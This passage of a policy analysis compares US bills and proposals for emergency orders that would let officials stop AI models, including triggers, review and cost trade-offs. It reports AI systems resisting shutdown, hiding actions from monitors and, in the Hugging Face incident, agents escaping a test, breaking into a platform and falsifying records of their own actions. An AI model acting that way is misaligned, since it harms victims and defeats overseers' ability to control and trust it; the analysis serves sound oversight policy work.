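Government direction weakens safety judgement when officials make engineering choices themselves or leave engineers to guess what they want. If a White House aide tells a developer exactly how to set a classifier, the engineers have less reason to look for a better setting and can blame the aide if it fails. A phone call saying officials are "uncomfortable" with a model may be worse. As at TEPCO, the company may obey a wish that nobody has examined, and no official has to defend it afterwards. Much of the current American system for reviewing new models works through informal requests like this.

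A government order to supply a model can override the engineers' judgement without weakening it. If a government takes a model that its developer considers unreliable and accepts the risk in writing, the people who use the model can still consult the developer's warning. The order would weaken the engineers' judgement if it also required them to certify the model as safe or stop recording its failures. Commanders could then not trust the technical finding, and engineers would learn that honest testing only causes trouble.

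Officials can decide how much risk is acceptable without doing this kind of damage, because engineers still have to measure the risk. They can also demand the developer's evidence, get a second opinion or require a plan for the worst case. A stop order is compatible with good engineering if it states the danger, sets a time limit and lets the developer choose the method where more than one would work. In the Friday evening case, an official could order the developer to stop the model from helping with attacks on power grids by 9 p.m., and to show by noon on Saturday how well its measures worked. The engineers might tighten a filter, suspend some accounts or switch off a feature, and they would be responsible for their choice. If the measures failed, the official could order the model offline and cite the engineers' own test results as the reason.

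## Proposed laws for emergency orders to AI developers

No American statute clearly authorises an official to give a developer even such a limited order. Four proposals in Congress would do so, and Anthropic has circulated a fifth. All five concern stop orders, so existing law would still govern a dispute over supply, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The other three congressional proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare these three:

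- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

Anthropic's draft law, which Politico reported on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge to suspend a model. Anthropic was the target of the June stop order, so it has an interest in how hard future orders are to issue.

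The FRONTIER column below describes the emergency power in the version introduced in July. A dash marks a detail missing from Hashim and colleagues' comparison or from press reports of Anthropic's draft.

| | Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | "Serious and immediate danger" | Release needs prior approval | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass injury or over $1 billion in damage |
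| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | Commerce regulator | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Technical finding | None from an independent body | Tests by government evaluators before deployment | Assessment by outside verifiers | Secretary's written finding; a preliminary one for a provisional order | Outside evaluators report imminent risks |
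| Remedies | From suspending accounts to full shutdown | Halt a model or block its release | Refuse approval | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Block release or suspend a model |
| Time limit on orders | None | — | — | — | — |
| Review | Petition to the secretary, then an appeals court | — | — | — | Judge decides beforehand |
| Developer's main duties | Keep a working off switch; report incidents | Safety framework; incident reports; access for evaluators | Verification and approval | Transparency; incident reports; audits | Testing; safety plans; incident reports; outside evaluation |
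| Start of emergency power | On enactment | Almost immediately | — | — | — |

### How the Kill Switch Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power in development. Within 90 days of enactment, the Homeland Security Department would have to require companies that offer these systems to maintain working ways to stop them, end users' access and suspend particular accounts. Developers of hosted models can mostly do this already, but a legal duty would reduce the risk that a company discovers during a crisis that its off switch does not work.

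The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
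- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. A developer that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must check its compliance by audit, inspection or other means. Such checks would be useful after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents falsified records of their own actions.

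A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A developer with annual sales above $7.3 billion takes in more than that a day on average, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it comply. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, but the quoted phrase is ambiguous. If it means the particular system, the law would not cover a new model in its first year, when its developer knows least about it. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from such systems in general, and the secretary must update the definition every year, but Congress could easily clarify the wording before passing the bill.

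Orders under the bill would have no expiry date. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. This is a serious omission because American emergencies tend to last a long time.

### Past incidents and foreseeable dangers

The Kill Switch Act would let the secretary issue an emergency order only after an incident. The incident need not have hurt anyone, so a model hiding its actions from its monitors would qualify. A forecast would not, however good the evidence. The bill also tells the secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving essential services to an earlier version. Such a requirement would make companies able to take these measures, but a credible risk alone would not let the secretary issue an emergency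 order.

The other proposals would apply before harm occurs. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The July version of the FRONTIER Act refers to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft is more specific. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a model could be stopped only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of over $1 billion of damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

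A past incident is easier to prove than a future risk. Investigators can examine logs and victims can describe their losses, whereas competent engineers may disagree about what a model will help someone do. A law that allows emergency orders only after an incident also makes it harder for an official to invent an emergency. But it would be of little use against the worst dangers, because if a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the government would want to act before anyone tried.

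A trigger based on future harm has to specify how likely that harm must be, and the reported wording of Anthropic's draft does not. In the earlier invented example, if the report was true, there was a 1% chance each day of a $10 billion attack. One judge might call that a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, while another might say that a 1% chance is not imminent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no recently disclosed incident has done $1 billion of damage or killed large numbers of people. This suggests that a judge would have few precedents for estimating the risk, though the threshold could still be met because the draft requires only a risk of such harm.

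The SAFE AI Act would also reduce the need to use emergency powers against slower dangers. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A developer whose systems were speeding up its research would then face a general rule, so officials would not have to decide when the acceleration became an emergency.

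### A judge before the order or after it

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company must take its model offline before it can contest the order. It then has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and a failure to answer counts as a refusal, so the company could wait a week for a decision. The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order if it files within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

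Business Today reports that under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, Commerce could not shut down a model by itself, even if it had determined that the danger was imminent. It would have to persuade a judge of the federal trial court in Washington. No other agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

Going to a judge need not take long, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. Officials would also have to submit sworn written evidence. Lutnick's letter in June apparently gave no facts, and a judge would almost certainly have asked for some. But a judge knows no more about jailbreaks than a commerce secretary does, and might defer to officials who invoked national security. The D.C. Circuit did much the same in April, when it let the Pentagon's blacklisting stand during the Iran war.

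The earlier invented figures allow a rough comparison of what each approach costs. A shutdown costs $50 million a day, and if the report is true, attacks do an expected $100 million of harm a day. Suppose that a judge takes one day and decides correctly, and that a review after the order takes seven days to correct a mistake. Waiting for the judge costs a net $50 million if the report is true, while ordering first wastes $350 million if it is false. If *p* is the probability that the report is true, ordering first is better when 50*p* is greater than 350(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 87.5%.

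The table applies the same method to two other cases. The partial restriction is the one described earlier, which costs $5 million a day and removes 80% of the harm.

| Measure | Damage from an attack | Ordering first is better if the report is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | $10 billion | 87.5% likely to be true |
| Full shutdown | $100 billion | 27% likely to be true |
| Partial restriction | $10 billion | 32% likely to be true |

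Prior approval is thus most valuable when the measure is burdensome and the report doubtful, and least valuable when the possible harm is enormous or the measure imposes little burden. A law could let officials order a tighter filter at once but require a judge's approval before they shut down a widely used product, unless an attack is in progress. The results depend heavily on the seven-day review period, and a quicker review would strengthen the case for issuing orders before review.

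Some people who want strict regulation object to Anthropic's version. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argues that the company seems more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, mainly in its emergency power and its lack of rule-making. He also offers a defence of limiting these powers, which is that they are the ones a president who disliked one AI company could most easily abuse. That fear is reasonable after June, but it justifies independent review of orders more clearly than it justifies a high threshold for harm.

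Anthropic's position has since changed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that would let the government block models deemed unsafe and would give evaluators "employee-like access" to the companies. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor.

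### Separating the evaluator from the decision

None of the five proposals is known to forbid an emergency order that a technical body thinks baseless. Two proposals from outside Congress come closer. Rasser argues that creating a credible evaluator and creating the legal authority to act on its findings are separate problems, and that Congress has to solve both. Without that authority, officials would still use unsuitable laws when the evaluator reported a danger. If Congress created the authority but no evaluator, they could act on claims that nobody had tested.

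He would therefore create a review agency by statute, with CAISI as its technical core. Its leaders would have fixed terms and its budget would be protected. In an emergency the process would have several steps:

1. The agency receives a credible report of an acute threat and opens a 72-hour review.
2. It can then issue a temporary order to reduce the danger.
3. Independent experts check the finding.
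4. The government must issue a written determination within 30 days, or the order lapses.

The developer could also go to court. Remedies would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might lead only to a repair and monitoring. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout. However, Rasser seems to let the same agency run the review and issue the order, so his proposal separates the two powers more than the institutions that hold them. The outside check in the third step is therefore important, because an agency that has already restricted a model may be reluctant to find that it was wrong.

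A proposal from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, would divide responsibility among three government bodies. CAISI would evaluate the model, CISA would supply information about threats, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, which would give CAISI a veto over stop orders. The executive branch would have to send its finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses within 48 hours, and an order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The criteria for restricting a model would be public, though some technical details could stay secret.

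But the same proposal would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend public access to a widely used model. Read literally, this means that officials who had proof that a model could disable a power grid would have to wait until someone used it to do so. The procedure is good, but it would work better if the trigger also covered imminent harm.

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, proposes a graduated response that would give developers a right of appeal as well as notice and time to make repairs. She also proposes a common scale for rating jailbreaks, like the one security specialists use for software flaws, so that officials and engineers mean the same thing by "severe". Under her proposal, before restricting a hosted American model, the government would have to show that attackers could not get the same capability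 from an open-weight or foreign one.

That last condition would make officials run the comparison they apparently skipped in June. It also rightly leaves out other hosted American models, because two developers could otherwise each escape an order by pointing to the other's product. It could still be too strict if an open-weight model had the same capability but took weeks of expert work to use.

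### A disputed jailbreak with no victims

Suppose one of these proposals is law when officials receive the Friday evening report about the power grid, and nobody knows of an attack.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary probably could not issue an order over a jailbreak demonstration. The bill excludes demonstrations that researchers produce during structured testing, and a jailbroken model is usually doing what a user asked. A determined official might argue that helping an attacker is a goal the developer never intended, since the bill's definition is very broad. If that argument failed, the commerce secretary could still send an export-control letter, because the bill does not change export law.

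The July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act that evening. A full order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order can rest on a preliminary determination (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would probably allow similar speed. The engineers' objections would matter only if they persuaded the secretary that the danger was not serious or immediate. But once the Act's evaluators were working inside the company, the secretary could call somebody who already knew the model and did not work for its developer.

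Under the MONITOR Act, outside verifiers would have assessed a model before its release, so officials would at least have a report to consult. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department could withdraw an approval overnight.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could seek a judge's order over the weekend. The outside evaluators would be the obvious witnesses, but they might not be ready. They must report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but that deadline does not limit how long the assessment takes. If the developer showed that several weaker models had the same capability, Commerce would probably lose, so a false alarm would do little damage. However, if a real danger took a week to demonstrate, the model would stay online in the meantime.

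Rasser's 72-hour review would end on Monday evening, so an attacker would have the weekend to use the model unless the agency finished early or the developer restricted the model voluntarily. Under Maldonado's process, the repair would at least start on Friday, when the government told the developer what it had found. The Atlantic Council's proposal would not allow an order, because no harm would be under way.

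### A model inside another company's systems

Suppose a model has broken into another company's systems and is still there. The Kill Switch Act fits this case well if the model is a public product that was working for a customer and began pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The secretary could consult two colleagues and order a shutdown within hours. CISA's specialists would shape the decision, but CAISI and the developer's safety staff would have no formal role.

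The bill is much less certain to cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes two obstacles: covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, and the main model was not available to outsiders. Anadolu also concluded that the attack might not have triggered the law. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role, but the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the admission, which may explain the poor fit.

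The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. The bill defines "red-teaming" as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. Congress could settle the matter by excluding only events that stay inside the test.

Officials would also have to know about the attack. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, so a company could comply with the law and still report such an attack long after the damage was done. For officials to act within hours, the law would also have to require companies to report within hours, at least while a system is still out of control.

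The July FRONTIER Act explicitly covers a model's internal use, so it would not matter that OpenAI had never released the prototype. Officials would have difficulty showing that a break-in at one company amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could point out that the agents had gained control of parts of a platform on which much of the industry depends. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language because of the incident.

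Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. The earlier tests might reveal a model's tendency to escape while its access was still limited. The act's emergency power could stop an attack quickly if the commerce secretary considered the danger serious and immediate. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before release, so a prototype could attack someone before its developer had applied.

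Anthropic's draft names both cyberattacks and models that evade control, but the Commerce Department would still have to convince a judge that more than $1 billion or more than 50 people were at risk. During a live attack, this step would take time and add little, because the victim's logs would already show what was happening. Hundreds of agents could do a great deal of damage while a government lawyer looked for a judge outside court hours. The draft would also bar the homeland security secretary from intervening in the meantime.

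A developer that knows its model is attacking someone will usually switch it off without an order. The emergency power would matter if the developer denied that the attacking agents were its own, wanted to keep the test running, or could not tell whether it had stopped them all. In the last case, the Kill Switch Act's inspection power might be more useful than its shutdown power.

### Capture and politicisation

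Most of these proposals depend on evaluators, some of whom would be paid by the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's draft forbids tying an evaluator's pay to the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The July FRONTIER Act would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether its "independent verification organizations" were independent of the industry. If the industry had captured the market for evaluators, these reports would probably take several years to reveal it.

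Government evaluators would avoid the problem of payment. Representative Josh Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced with a Republican in November, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That is a better rule for ordinary reviews than the Kill Switch Act's treatment of silence as a refusal, because it gives officials a reason to finish on time.

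Rasser responds to the fear of capture by arguing that it had already happened in June, when one company's untested claim led the government to shut down another's product. Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes simple rivalry an unlikely motive, but his point holds because officials who cannot test a claim have to decide whom to believe.

Politicisation is harder to prevent by statute. Fixed terms and written findings would have made it harder for the White House to remove CAISI's director after four days or to stop CAISI's publications. But these protections might be weaker than they appear, because Trump has disputed Congress's power to stop a president from dismissing agency heads. Most of these proposals also give the emergency decision to the secretary of commerce or homeland security, whom the president can dismiss at will. Judicial review is therefore the main protection against an order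 meant to punish a company.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would become available almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, the commerce secretary would have a clear power to halt models during that time, but little more technical advice than Lutnick had in June. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring CAISI's opinion as soon as the emergency power takes effect.

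Evaluation could also give developers another reason to be less candid, so the Atlantic Council recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what a company volunteers. A mandatory test would meet this condition, but the duty to report incidents would not, because it relies on the company to notice and admit to them.

### Open-weight and foreign models

An order to a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is published, and these bills would not change that. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, so it might not cover a company that only publishes a model's weights. But when updating the act's definitions, the secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available. Maldonado proposes evaluating open-weight models before publication. An approval requirement like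 the MONITOR Act's could achieve this for American developers.

The United States has less power over foreign developers. It could threaten sanctions, or forbid American cloud companies to host a dangerous Chinese model, but it could not make the developer switch the model off. Strict American rules could even move some users to models that no American official can restrict. This is a good argument against stopping a model for capabilities that its foreign rivals already have, but a weak one against having an emergency power, because the most capable models and the ones that have attacked other companies are still American and hosted.

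### Where the proposals stand

None of the five is law in early December 2026, and all but one are less than three months old or still being rewritten.

- **Kill Switch Act:** Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee.
- **FRONTIER Act:** the original, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan published a summary of her revision on 19 November, and the bill's text had not followed a week later.
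- **SAFE AI Act:** it is a discussion draft, which its sponsors have not formally introduced.
- **MONITOR Act:** Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December.
- **Anthropic's draft:** it was still a private document in early November.

The revised FRONTIER Act would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte, who co-wrote the original version, had not accepted these changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft would also override them, which many Democrats oppose.

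Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will be part of the House leadership. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities in the new Congress at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that members have not agreed on which measures a final law should contain, and that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.
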